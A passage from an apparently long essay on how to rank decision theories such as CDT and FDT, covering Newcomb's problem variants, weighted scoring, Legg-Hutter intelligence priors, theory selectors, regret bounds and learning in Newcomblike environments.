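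CDT's rivals may also fail the same test. Conitzer had earlier published a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, against EDT agents in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where an agent can't remember whether she has woken before. Parfit's hitchhiker can be used against FDT, because an FDT agent who has reached the city pays the driver $1,000 that she could keep. FDT's defenders will answer that this policy got her the ride, which is true if the comparison starts in the desert. The CDT buyer in Adversarial Offer can't be defended this way, because his willingness to buy never brought him an earlier benefit.

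## Can environments be weighted to produce a single ranking?

A loss in one problem matters more if agents meet that problem often. Dominance ignores how often they meet it, but a weighted score does not. We give every environment E a weight w(E), choose weights that add up to 1, and sum a theory's weighted payoffs:

S(T) = Σ w(E) V(T, E).

The theory with the highest score ranks first. In the earlier invented example, theory A's payoffs in the three environments are 10, 2 and 5, and theory C's are 4, 9 and 5, so neither dominates the other. At equal weights, A scores about 5.7 and C scores 6. If E1 has weight 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, A scores 8.7 and C scores 4.6.

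A weighted score can compare any two theories, and if every weight is positive, it never contradicts dominance. But it requires payoffs in different environments to be on a common scale. Multiplying every payoff in E1 by ten doesn't affect dominance, but with equal weights it puts A ahead of C.

The score also needs weights, and dominance can't supply them. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Clifton and a co-author note that arguments against dominated strategies show only that an agent should behave as if she had some prior, not which one.

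### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz argues in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that committing ourselves now to one-boxing, in case we ever meet Newcomb's predictor, would clearly benefit us only if the commitment made no difference anywhere else. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the commitment is a disadvantage. The agent may take an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A demon has worked out what she would do in Newcomb's problem, and has put $1 million in the opaque box only if she would take both boxes there.

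Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge, since nothing depends on what the agent does in it. CDT agents find the million and FDT agents don't. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post defending FDT, proposes scoring theories over a list of problems that includes this one. With perfect predictors, the payoffs are:

| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| FDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
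| CDT | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If Newcomb's problem has weight p and the Revenge has weight 1 − p, FDT scores $1,000 + $999,000 × p and CDT scores $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × p. FDT scores higher only if p is above about 0.5003, so at equal weights CDT leads, $501,000 to $500,500.

Two well-known rules need no weights. Maximin picks the theory with the highest minimum payoff. That minimum is $1,000 for both FDT and CDT, so they tie. Minimax regret measures how far each theory falls short of the best theory on the list in each environment, and picks the theory whose largest shortfall is smallest. FDT falls $1,000,000 short in the Revenge, while CDT falls $999,000 short in Newcomb's problem, so minimax regret favours CDT by $1,000.

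### Newcomb's Apology

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* answers the Revenge with the opposite case, Newcomb's Apology. The predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Everyone again takes both boxes, but this time FDT agents get $1,001,000 and CDT agents get $1,000.

If all three problems have equal weight, FDT scores about $667,000 and CDT about $334,000. Minimax regret no longer favours CDT, because CDT now falls $1,000,000 short in the Apology, the same as FDT's shortfall in the Revenge. Maximin still gives a tie.

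The post adds another pair of mirror images, in which a predictor reads the agent's decision theory directly. In one problem the predictor gives $1 million to CDT agents and nothing to FDT agents, and in the other the reverse. FDT's lead over CDT across all five problems is:

$999,000 × w(Newcomb) + $1,000,000 × [w(Apology) − w(Revenge) + w(pays FDT) − w(pays CDT)].

If each problem has the same weight as its mirror image, the bracket is zero and FDT leads by $999,000 × w(Newcomb). On this argument, we can include unfair and deceptive problems, but they cancel out, so only the fair problems affect the ranking. The poster thinks FDT wins many of those.

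### Do the mirror images cancel?

One commenter on the post objected that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the predictor punishes anyone who picks the option with the best effects. If so, perhaps it also needs a mirror image, in which the predictor fills the opaque box only if she expects the agent to take both boxes in the mirror-image problem itself. CDT agents take both and get $1,001,000. FDT agents do the same, because taking both now earns them more. The two theories tie in the mirror image, so it doesn't offset FDT's lead in Newcomb's problem. This is a good reason to treat Newcomb's problem differently from the Revenge.

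Diagonal problems do cancel out, because FDT agents get $1,000 less than CDT agents in DP(FDT) and $1,000 more in DP(CDT). This assumes that each agent can work out what the other's theory permits.

Nothing offsets FDT's loss in Schwarz's Procreation case, though. An FDT agent whose father followed FDT fares worse than a CDT agent with the same father. If the father had instead followed CDT and had a child anyway, the two agents would do equally well, because both would stay childless. The FDT agent would do so because FDT's output had no bearing on the father's choice, and the CDT agent because she takes her existence as given whatever theory he followed. So even if the unfair problems were perfectly symmetrical, the ranking would still depend on how much weight Procreation has compared with Newcomb's problem.

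The symmetry also has to be nearly exact if fair predictors are rare. Suppose Newcomb's problem has a weight of 1% and the problems that reward a theory by name cancel out. CDT then ranks first once the Revenge's weight exceeds the Apology's by one percentage point.

Schwarz says that without more information about the world, we can't tell whether we are more likely to face Newcomb's problem or the Revenge. The same seems true of the Revenge and the Apology. The symmetry argument requires equal weights, but not knowing which of two problems is more likely is different from knowing that they are equally likely.

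A commenter on Schwarz's post thought we do know something about the frequencies. People often assess someone's character before offering her trust or power, and they rarely reward her for being untrustworthy. An employer who hires someone because she kept her promises elsewhere puts her in something like the Apology. If such employers are common, the Apology deserves more weight than the Revenge, and FDT's lead grows. This weighting would rest on evidence about the world rather than on symmetry. A reply questioned how far this supports FDT, since real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, and a CDT agent with those values has ordinary reasons to keep her promises.

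### What the simulated agent knows

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* classes the Revenge as deceptive. To find out what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem, the demon has to simulate her facing what looks like that problem, although the money is really at stake in the Revenge. An FDT agent who knew the whole arrangement would decide together what to do when she seems to be in Newcomb's problem and what to do when she seems to be in the Revenge. She would take both boxes each time, because that would earn her $1,001,000, while taking one box each time would earn her nothing.

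A commenter objected that this amounts to telling the simulated agent that she is a simulation, so her choice no longer shows what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem. The reply was that the agent needs to know only that she might be a simulation and how likely that is. But then her choice in one problem depends on which other problems she might be facing.

An example from the same thread combines Mini Newcomb, which has stakes of $1 and $1,000, with Bloody Revenge, which has stakes of $1 million and $1 billion. The result of Bloody Revenge depends on what the agent does in Mini Newcomb. On its own, Mini Newcomb is an easy case for one-boxing. But if both problems are equally likely, an FDT agent who seems to be in Mini Newcomb takes both boxes, because one-boxing gains about $1,000 if the problem is real, while two-boxing gains $1 billion if she is a simulation inside Bloody Revenge.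 She would take one box only if she thought Mini Newcomb was about a million times more likely than Bloody Revenge.

This is a problem for the scoring formula, which treats V(T, E) as fixed before anyone chooses the weights. If the agent knows the weights, her payoffs depend on them. An FDT agent who knows that Newcomb's problem has weight p and the Revenge has weight 1 − p will one-box only if p is above about 0.5003. Her score is then never lower than that of an agent who always takes both boxes.

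The same information could help a CDT agent. A commenter pointed out that if she may be the simulation, her choice may cause the predictor to fill the box. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and cares about the real agent's winnings either way. One-boxing has a 50% chance of putting $1 million in the box, worth $500,000, while two-boxing has a 50% chance of adding $1,000, worth $500. She takes one box, as an FDT agent would, so the $999,000 term in the formula disappears. This works only if the predictor runs a simulation that the agent can't distinguish from reality.

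FDT's advantage against less powerful predictors is also disputed. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* uses Parfit's hitchhiker as its realistic example, since drivers and employers often do respond to signs of what a person will do later. One commenter replied that an ordinary driver looks at a passenger's face and doesn't run anything like the passenger's decision function, in which case FDT would give the passenger no reason to pay. The commenter was unsure, and the answer depends on the map of dependencies that FDT's proponents don't yet know how to draw.

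### No free lunch

The post compares these unrestricted lists of problems to the ones covered by the no-free-lunch theorems. The best-known of these theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997, is about methods of searching for the best item in a finite set. If we average over every possible way of assigning values to the items, all methods that never check the same item twice do equally well.

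Suppose, for example, that an agent sees two binary digits and has to guess the third. If all eight possible sequences (000, 001, 010 and so on) have equal weight, every rule for guessing is right half the time, because any two digits are equally likely to be followed by a 0 or a 1. Now suppose that 000 and 111 have a weight of one quarter each, while the other six sequences have one twelfth each. Guessing that the second digit will repeat is then right two thirds of the time, and guessing that it will change is right one third of the time.

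Equal weights imply that the digits seen so far are no evidence about the next one. This is a strong claim about the world, even though equal weights might look neutral, and an agent who accepted it could never learn from experience.

Decision theories differ somewhat, because their followers usually know which problem they face. Theories can tie once the problem descriptions can be false. A commenter imagined "Bad Decision Theory", whose followers always do the opposite of what CDT recommends. Suppose an agent hears that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing. If the description is true, a CDT agent gets $10 and a follower of Bad Decision Theory gets nothing. If the amounts are actually swapped, so are the results. With equal weight on true and false descriptions, each theory averages $5. CDT scores higher only if true descriptions are more common.

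The ranking under equal weights also depends on how we count environments. With Newcomb's problem, the Revenge and the Apology at equal weight, FDT leads by an average of $333,000. If we split the Revenge into two problems, one with a red demon and one with a blue demon, and weight all four problems equally, CDT leads with an average of $501,000 to FDT's $500,750, although the demon's colour affects nobody's choice or payoff.

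The poster concludes that anyone who runs into a no-free-lunch theorem needs a prior, and should mostly consider cases where agents have a decent model of the world. This is sensible advice for choosing weights, but it doesn't establish how common the Revenge is. A theorist who thinks agents often misjudge their situation can reasonably choose different weights.

### Weighting by simplicity

One attempt to choose weights in a principled way gives simpler environments more weight. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2007 as a measure of intelligence, which they understood as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the version that Leike and Hutter analyse, the intelligence of a policy P is

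Υ(P) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(P, ν),

where ν runs over all computable environments and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

The length of the shortest program depends on which universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) runs it. This matters little for pure prediction, because changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, and so changes the number of mistakes a predictor makes by a bounded amount.

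Leike and Hutter proved that nothing similar holds for agents that act. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has the highest possible intelligence score if the score and AIXI's prior use the same machine, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if they use different machines.

The proof uses what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy P, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent does what P would do. The first time she does anything else, her reward drops to zero and stays there. The dogmatic prior comes from choosing a machine that gives this environment 100 times as much weight as the ordinary mixture.

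As long as the agent follows P, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions, so her observations never change the 100-to-1 odds in favor of the punishing environment. If she deviated, she could earn a reward only in the ordinary mixture. Even if she received the maximum payoff of 1 there, her expected payoff would be 1/101, or about 0.0099. She therefore keeps following P as long as its expected payoff is above 0.01, and never learns that deviating would go unpunished.

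Suppose she earns 1 for each correctly predicted binary digit and P gets one digit in three right. She will stick with P, although guessing at random would be right half the time.

An adversary can also keep the agent fixed and choose the weights used to score her. For example, one environment might give the agent the maximum reward forever if her first action is the right one, and nothing forever otherwise. If that environment has 99.9% of the weight, every policy that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and every other policy scores below 0.001. Whatever AIXI's first action is, some machine gives this much weight to an environment where that action is wrong. Similarly, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some machine puts it almost at the top of the ranking.

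Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior, under which every policy ties for an agent who cares only about a fixed number of rounds. In the two-action case, the machine combines each of her actions with a random bit before passing it on, so her actions don't affect her observations or rewards. So the no-free-lunch result also holds when the prior covers every computable environment.

These priors look contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that we should regard the machines behind them as unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. Markus Müller tried to find one by studying how easily machines simulate each other, but the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. We could instead require that short programs translate between a candidate machine and some reference machine. That would exclude dogmatic priors built around complicated policies, though perhaps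 not one built around doing nothing, which a short program can describe. We would also still have to choose the reference machine.

The weights matter a great deal because dominance rules out no policy in this class of environments. Leike and Hutter found one remaining standard that is neither trivial nor dependent on the machine. It requires an agent's average shortfall from the best she could still achieve to shrink towards zero over time. An agent can meet this standard by walking into a trap where no agent could earn anything, since she then achieves the best that is still possible.

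### Letting decision criteria compete

Evolutionary models get their weights from the situations a population encounters. *The ecological rationality of decision criteria* (Galeazzi and Galeazzi, 2020) used simulations to compare four rules for agents who are unsure what probabilities to use.

Their example of a bag of marbles shows how the rules differ. The bag holds seven red marbles, one blue marble and two more that could be either colour, so the chance of drawing blue is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. A winning bet on red pays 1 and a winning bet on blue pays 3.

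- An expected utility maximiser averages the three chances to 0.2. She values red at 0.8 and blue at 0.6, and bets on red.
- A maximin agent compares the lowest expected payoffs, which are 0.7 for red and 0.3 for blue, and also bets on red.
- A linear regret minimiser compares each bet with what she would win if she knew which marble was coming. Her largest expected regret is 0.9 for either bet, so she is indifferent.
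- A nonlinear regret minimiser compares each bet with the better bet for the bag's true contents. Her largest regret is 0.2 for red and 0.6 for blue, so she bets on red.

In each simulation run, Galeazzi and Galeazzi generated 10,000 symmetric two-player games with random payoffs. For each game, they drew a random set of probability distributions over the opponent's actions and gave all players the same set, so that no rule could win through better information. They paired every rule with every other and with itself, and recorded the average payoffs. They varied the number of actions from 2 to 15 and the number of distributions from 2 to 7, with ten runs for each combination.

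If we treat each of the four possible opponents as an environment, expected utility often strictly dominated the other rules. With at least five actions and at least three distributions, it had the highest average against every opponent in at least nine runs out of ten. A population of expected utility maximisers would then resist invasion by followers of the other rules. But the margins could be small. In one run with three actions, expected utility beat the runner-up by less than half a percent against every opponent.

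Linear regret usually did best in games with only two actions, although its lead was rarely statistically significant. Galeazzi and Galeazzi attributed its successes to agents' mistaken beliefs. When they replaced the opponent with a chance event whose true probabilities lay within the range the agents considered, expected utility did best in almost every setting. When the true probabilities lay outside that range, the results again resembled those from the games. As with deceptive problems, the ranking depended partly on how often agents were wrong about their situation.

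The simulations leave out predictors, so they don't compare CDT, EDT and FDT. Two players with the same rule and the same beliefs will choose the same action if the rule breaks ties in a fixed way. An FDT agent could exploit this in a prisoner's dilemma, but the simulated players act on randomly drawn beliefs about their opponents and ignore the connection.

Evolution doesn't remove the need to choose weights either. Galeazzi and Galeazzi drew payoffs uniformly from a fixed range, and other distributions could favour other rules. Their introductory example has two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, maximin agents and expected utility maximisers both defect, so they do equally well against any given opponent. In the other game, each player can take a safe action that always pays 1, or a risky action that pays 3 if the opponent also takes it and 0 otherwise. Maximin agents take the safe action,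 while expected utility maximisers who think their opponent is equally likely to take either action choose the risky one. The expected utility maximisers do better only if they make up more than a third of the population. The environment here includes the other agents, so the right weights change as one rule spreads.

### Would a theory recommend itself?

In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) asks whether a decision theory would recommend itself to an agent choosing which theory to use, instead of judging theories by an outside standard. He thinks a theory that wouldn't recommend itself can't be correct, because it can't be irrational to use the correct theory of rationality.

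He offers this as an improvement on arguments that show a theory losing money in one carefully chosen situation. Maximin is easy to criticize this way. Suppose an agent can choose between 1 for certain and a bet that pays 3 if it rains tomorrow, and then between another 1 for certain and a bet that pays 3 if it doesn't rain. Maximin requires the certain payoff both times, for a total of 2, although taking both bets guarantees 3. Pettigrew replies that a theory that does badly here might make up for it in other situations. A causal theorist who loses money in Adversarial Offer can give the same reply. Checking whether the gains outweigh the losses requires weighing decision problems against each other, and Pettigrew uses each theory to do the weighing.

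His basic test covers problems with two options, two states and payoffs between 0 and 1. The agent has a probability distribution over the problems she might face. She evaluates each decision theory as if it were an option, by looking at what it would lead her to choose in each problem.

Expected utility theory always passes because it picks an option with the highest expected payoff in every problem, so no rival can have a higher average, whatever distribution the agent uses. The proof requires that the states don't depend on the agent's choices.

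Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which allows an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes, often fails. One version squares the probability of doing better than a given level. An even chance of 3 or nothing is then worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the agent prefers a certain payoff of 1. But suppose she has to plan before she knows whether she will face that choice, with a 50% chance that she will and a 50% chance that somebody will give her 3 instead. If she plans to take the certain payoff, she is sure of at least 1 and has an even chance of 2 more, which the theory values at 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. If she plans to gamble, she has a 75% chance of 3, which it values at 0.5625 × 3 = 1.6875. The theory therefore recommends a rule that gambles, although it will recommend the certain payoff if she faces the choice.

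Pettigrew found similar failures with a uniform distribution over his two-option problems. The squaring version ranked milder versions of itself above itself, but it didn't rank plain expected utility above itself. He also tested six rules for agents whose credences are ranges instead of single numbers. Only the rule of acting on the midpoint of the range always recommended itself.

One of the rules that failed for some ranges ranks options by their lowest expected payoff. A causal theorist could use that rule to avoid buying a box in Adversarial Offer, so its failure is some evidence against repairing CDT this way. The evidence isn't decisive, because the failures Pettigrew reports depend on his choice of distributions, and his problems contain no predictors.

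Passing the test is weak evidence for a theory. A theory that permits every option passes, since it also permits using itself. Maximin passes too, even though it loses money on the bets about rain. The agent might face a problem in which every option pays nothing, so the worst case is zero under any theory, and maximin ranks no other theory above itself.

Pettigrew leaves open whether the causal and evidential versions of expected utility theory recommend themselves. With Newcomb's problem and the Revenge, CDT's recommendation depends on when the agent chooses a theory. Before the predictor or the demon has examined her, her choice affects what they put in the box, so CDT recommends FDT if Newcomb's problem has a weight above about 0.5003, and itself if the weight is lower. After the examination, the contents are fixed and the only effect of following FDT would be to lose her $1,000 in Newcomb's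 problem, so CDT recommends itself as long as Newcomb's problem has any weight.

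## Can a procedure that picks the winning theory each time escape the problem?

The top-ranked theory may still do worse than its rivals in some environments, whatever weights we choose. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, suggested a way around this in a LessWrong discussion around January 2019. Suppose one decision theory does well on some problems and badly on others, and another theory does the reverse. An agent could work out which kind of problem she is facing and apply the theory that does better on it. Dai pointed out that this two-step procedure is itself a decision theory, so a theory that does well on both kinds of problem ought to exist.

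The discussion was about Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. She can simulate the predictor and learn what is in box B, so she seems to have no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. A predictor who foresees this by general reasoning leaves box B empty, while a simpler agent who just takes one box gets the million. Dai's questioner suspected that any theory that did well on this problem would do badly on others.

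### When a selector dominates its components

Call Dai's procedure a selector, M. Given a list of theories,

M(E) = the output, in E, of the theory T on the list with the highest V(T, E),

with some fixed rule for ties. Suppose that an agent who uses M always identifies her environment, that doing so costs her nothing, and that anybody who makes T's choice in E gets T's payoff there. She then earns, in every environment, the highest payoff that any theory on the list earns. M therefore weakly dominates every theory that some other theory on the list beats somewhere. If one theory on the list is already best, M only ties with it.

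Theories A and C from the first invented example earn (10, 2, 5) and (4, 9, 5), so a selector between them earns (10, 9, 5) and weakly dominates both. A selector between CDT and EDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion case, as FDT does. But in Parfit's hitchhiker, neither CDT nor EDT recommends paying the driver, so the selector doesn't either, and FDT still weakly dominates it over the three problems.

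### Errors and costs

Now suppose T1 earns 10 in E1 and 0 in E2, and T2 earns 0 in E1 and 10 in E2. A realistic selector might pick the wrong theory 10% of the time and lose 0.5 in identifying the environment. It would then earn 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.5 = 8.5 in each environment.

| | E1 | E2 | Average at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| T2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Perfect, free selector | 10 | 10 | 10 |
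| Selector with errors and costs | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The perfect selector weakly dominates both theories, but the realistic one dominates neither, because T1 earns more in E1 and T2 earns more in E2. Even a tiny error rate or cost would have this effect. The realistic selector still has a higher average than T1 unless E1 has a weight of at least 0.85, and a higher average than T2 unless E2 has that much weight. It also beats both theories under maximin and minimax regret. An agent who doesn't know which environment she will face therefore has good reason to use it.

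That advice depends on how bad the errors are. If the wrong theory lost 100 instead of earning nothing, the realistic selector would average −1.5 in each environment, and a cautious theory that earned 5 in both would do better.

Identifying the problem can change the payoff. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) imagines an environment that rewards a program according to whether it outputs A or B and whether it finishes quickly or slowly. A program that can calculate all four rewards in time can pick the best combination, so the problem seems fair even though the payoff depends partly on how the program runs. But code that handles more situations takes longer to run, and a program with too much of it may miss the deadline for the quick options. A selector that covers many environments could therefore lose to a program that does only one thing.

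### Environments that look alike

A selector also needs some way to tell environments apart before its choice matters. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested learners in a setting where this is difficult. An agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but she doesn't know which is which. In a safe world these are the only payoffs, but in a risky world she occasionally loses 1,000 when she chooses the better-looking arm.

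They compared a Bayesian learner with an infra-Bayesian one. The Bayesian learner gave risky worlds a prior probability of 1%. The infra-Bayesian learner assigned no probability to the world being risky, and ranked each option by its expected payoff in the worse of the two kinds of world. These are the median amounts by which each fell short of an agent who knew the true world:

| | 99% of worlds risky | 1% of worlds risky |
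|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian learner | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| Bayesian learner expecting safety | 609.6 | 0.4 |

A Bayesian learner with the correct prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian one in the mostly risky setting, so the large loss comes from the mistaken prior rather than from Bayesian learning itself.

A perfect selector would use the cautious learner in risky worlds and the confident one in safe worlds. But the two worlds give almost identical evidence until a catastrophe happens. The reported losses imply that each pull of the trapped arm has about a 1% chance of causing one. An agent could pull that arm 50 times in a risky world and have a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong, although her average loss from those pulls would be 480. Trying the arm to find out which learner to use loses about as much as using the wrong one.

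Some of these difficulties disappear given unlimited time. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) defines value-stable environments, in which the best value remains achievable after any finite sequence of actions. For any countable class of these environments, a single policy achieves the best possible long-run value in every member. The buddy environments are not value-stable because one action settles all the later rewards, so a selector that takes the wrong action cannot recover by learning.

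### Copying a theory's choice

Even a selector that identifies every environment correctly may not get the winning theory's payoff. If E1 pays 10 only to agents who actually run T1, an agent who runs M and copies T1's choice gets nothing. In Agent Simulates Predictor, if the predictor can analyse only simple programs, she may recognise one that always takes one box but fail to understand a larger selector that contains that program and several others.

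Newcomb's Revenge causes a different problem. Here the demon fills the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. With perfect predictors, a selector between FDT and CDT should apparently use FDT in Newcomb's problem and CDT in the Revenge:

| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| FDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| What M's formula promises | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
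| What M's follower gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows M takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so the demon leaves the opaque box empty in the Revenge. Copying CDT's choice in the Revenge doesn't help, because CDT agents get their million there for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent could win in the Revenge by taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem too, but would then only match CDT. Even an agent who recognises both problems perfectly can't get the million in both.

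Dai's argument is more convincing for problems that are fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because fairness rules out this kind of link between problems.

### The selector's own diagonal problem

M is a decision theory, so it has a fair diagonal problem. In Skalse's version, an agent takes either a transparent box with $1,000 or an opaque box. The opaque box is empty if M permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise. Let M choose between two simple theories, one that always takes the transparent box and one that always takes the opaque box.

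If M applies the theory that takes the transparent box, the opaque box holds $2,000. The other theory then has the higher payoff, so M should have applied that one. But if M applies that one, the opaque box is empty and the theory that takes the transparent box has the higher payoff, so neither choice satisfies M's definition.

We can complete the definition by adding a default for such cases. But whichever box M then takes, the component theory that always takes the other box earns $1,000 more. So M doesn't weakly dominate both of its component theories, even though it makes no errors and pays no costs.

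Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a similar contradiction in a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option pays ½ for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, takes the certain ½, and nothing otherwise. An agent who knew what each option was worth and always took the better one would know what she would choose, and would then prefer the other option. They conclude that no deterministic agent can both have complete knowledge of this problem and choose optimally in it.

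### What justifies the selection?

M picks the theory with the highest V(T, E), so to use M we must first decide how to measure V. Suppose an agent in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem is looking at the million. M applies FDT if we measure V from before the prediction, and CDT if we measure it from the moment she sees the money. A causal theorist and a functional theorist could therefore both accept M and still disagree about what to do.

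An imperfect selector also needs a rule for handling doubt about the environment. It could follow the theory that does best in the most probable environment, the one with the highest weighted average, or the one with the best worst case. Choosing among these rules is another decision problem, which might call for a selector of selectors, and so on.

Lin describes this as the regress problem of deciding how to decide. Any decision uses some method, choosing that method is a higher-order decision, and that decision needs a method too. In daily life people stop at some point, but it is hard to explain why stopping there is rational.

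We might try to stop the regress by imagining a chooser outside the world who picks a theory for agents inside it. CDT, EDT and FDT would give her the same advice, because nobody predicts her and nothing that has already happened depends on her choice. But a real agent is not in her position, and a causal theorist will ask why that advice should bind someone already standing in front of a full box. Passing Pettigrew's test is only weak evidence for a theory, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

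### Learning from a track record

Another option is to select a theory by its past results. In prediction with expert advice, a learner faces many rounds and has a fixed list of experts, which could be people, forecasting methods or decision theories. In each round she follows one expert's advice, then sees every expert's loss on a scale from 0 to 1. Her regret is her total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert.

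A simple method keeps this regret small whatever the sequence of losses. It starts each of N experts with a weight of 1. After each round, it multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that expert's loss in the round and η is a small positive number. It follows each expert with probability proportional to its weight.

To see why this works, let L be the learner's total expected loss over n rounds, and L\* the best expert's total loss. In each round, the logarithm of the total weight changes by at most −η times the learner's expected loss, plus η²/8. It starts at ln N, so it ends no higher than ln N − ηL + η²n/8. It also can't end below −ηL\*, the logarithm of the best expert's own weight. Therefore

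L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηn/8.

The best choice of η makes the right-hand side √(n ln N / 2). With two experts and 10,000 rounds, the learner's expected regret is at most about 59, or 0.006 per round. If she uses T1 and T2 as her experts and every round takes place in E1, she averages at least 9.94 of the possible 10 per round, even though no one tells her she is in E1.

An agent usually sees only the result of her own choice. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives a regret bound of √(7nk ln k) for EXP3, a standard algorithm for this harder setting, with k options and n rounds. With two options and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 312, or 0.03 per round.

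These guarantees are weaker than the one Dai's selector would provide, because they compare the learner with the best single expert over all rounds. If E1 and E2 alternate, T1 and T2 each average 5, so the learner is guaranteed an average of only about 4.94, while a perfect selector would earn 10. She can close this gap if each problem comes with a recognisable label. With 20 kinds of problem and two theories, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to assign a theory to each kind, and she can treat each assignment as an expert. Her regret bound over 10,000 rounds is then only 263, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of experts. However, maintaining a million weights adds to the work of selecting a theory.

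### Schurz's argument for meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses results of this kind to answer Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that we can't justify learning from experience by pointing out that it has worked so far, because that argument already relies on learning from experience. Schurz concedes that we can't prove induction will succeed, but he argues that one form of it is optimal, meaning that no available alternative does better in the long run.

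Meta-induction applies induction to the track records of prediction methods. A meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of the methods' predictions, giving more weight to methods that have outperformed her so far. If a clairvoyant starts beating the scientists, she begins to follow the clairvoyant. Mathematical bounds on her regret guarantee that, in any possible world, her average success eventually matches that of the best method, without assuming that the future resembles the past. This supports scientific induction indirectly, since an optimal method favours it for having the best record to date.

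The meta-inductivist comes close to what we wanted from a best theory, because in every world her long-run average success is at least as high as that of every method on her list. But the guarantee covers only methods whose predictions she can see, so a clairvoyant who does not reveal her predictions can still beat her. She may also lag behind the best method in the short run, because she has to learn which methods are good.

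She must also be able to average predictions or randomise. Suppose she must predict 0 or 1 by a deterministic rule, and the world always produces the opposite digit. She is wrong in all 10,000 rounds, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right in at least 5,000 of them. If she is allowed to predict ½, doing so limits her loss to ½ per round.

Even where the guarantee holds, it compares methods by how well they predicted the events that actually occurred. That is the right comparison for a forecaster whose predictions don't affect the weather. But an agent facing Newcomb's predictor would have found different contents in the boxes if she had followed a different expert.

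### When the environment responds to the learner

Arora, Dekel and Tewari explain the problem with ordinary regret in such cases. It compares the learner's loss with the loss another action would have produced in each round, given her earlier actions. If her opponent reacts to her past actions, the second loss is what she would have suffered by secretly playing the other action while her opponent reacted to her original ones. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation of ordinary regret against an opponent who adapts.

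Arora and colleagues instead propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what she would have lost if she had played one fixed action throughout and her opponent had reacted to that. They then prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose she opens with action y with probability p. If she opens with y, her opponent makes her lose 1 in every later round, whatever she does afterwards. Otherwise, she loses nothing. Over 10,000 rounds with p = ½, she loses about 5,000 on average, while a learner who always played another action would lose nothing. Her ordinary regret is zero, because from the second round on, her choice of action doesn't affect her loss.

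A learner can still bound her policy regret if the opponent remembers only the last m actions. She plays each action for a block of τ rounds, long enough for the opponent's reaction to settle, and updates her weights once per block. If R(n) is her ordinary regret bound for n rounds, her policy regret over n rounds is at most τR(n/τ) + nm/τ + τ. With two actions, 10,000 rounds, a memory of one action and blocks of ten rounds, this bound is about 1,995, compared with 312 for ordinary regret.

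Newcomb's predictor responds to the learner's policy, including how likely she is to take each action. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study how standard learning algorithms behave with predictors of this kind. Their learners estimate the value of each action from the rewards it has brought, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

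In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10 if the predictor expected it and nothing otherwise, and two-boxing always pays 5 more. The predictor knows the learner's probability x of one-boxing and expects one-boxing with the same probability. One-boxing therefore earns 10x on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10x. The learner's overall average is 5 + 5x, so the best policy is always to one-box, which earns 10. But at every value of x, she finds that two-boxing pays 5 more on average. The more she learns, the more often she takes both boxes, and her average falls towards 5. Once she always two-boxes, she has no ordinary regret, since one-boxing with an empty box would have earned nothing, but her policy regret is 5 in every round.

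Bell and colleagues prove that this is general. If such a learner settles on a policy, and her estimates are accurate for that policy, it must be ratifiable, meaning that it takes only actions that are best given that she follows it. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem. (A learner who stops experimenting early may settle on one-boxing, because she never collects the evidence in favour of taking both.)

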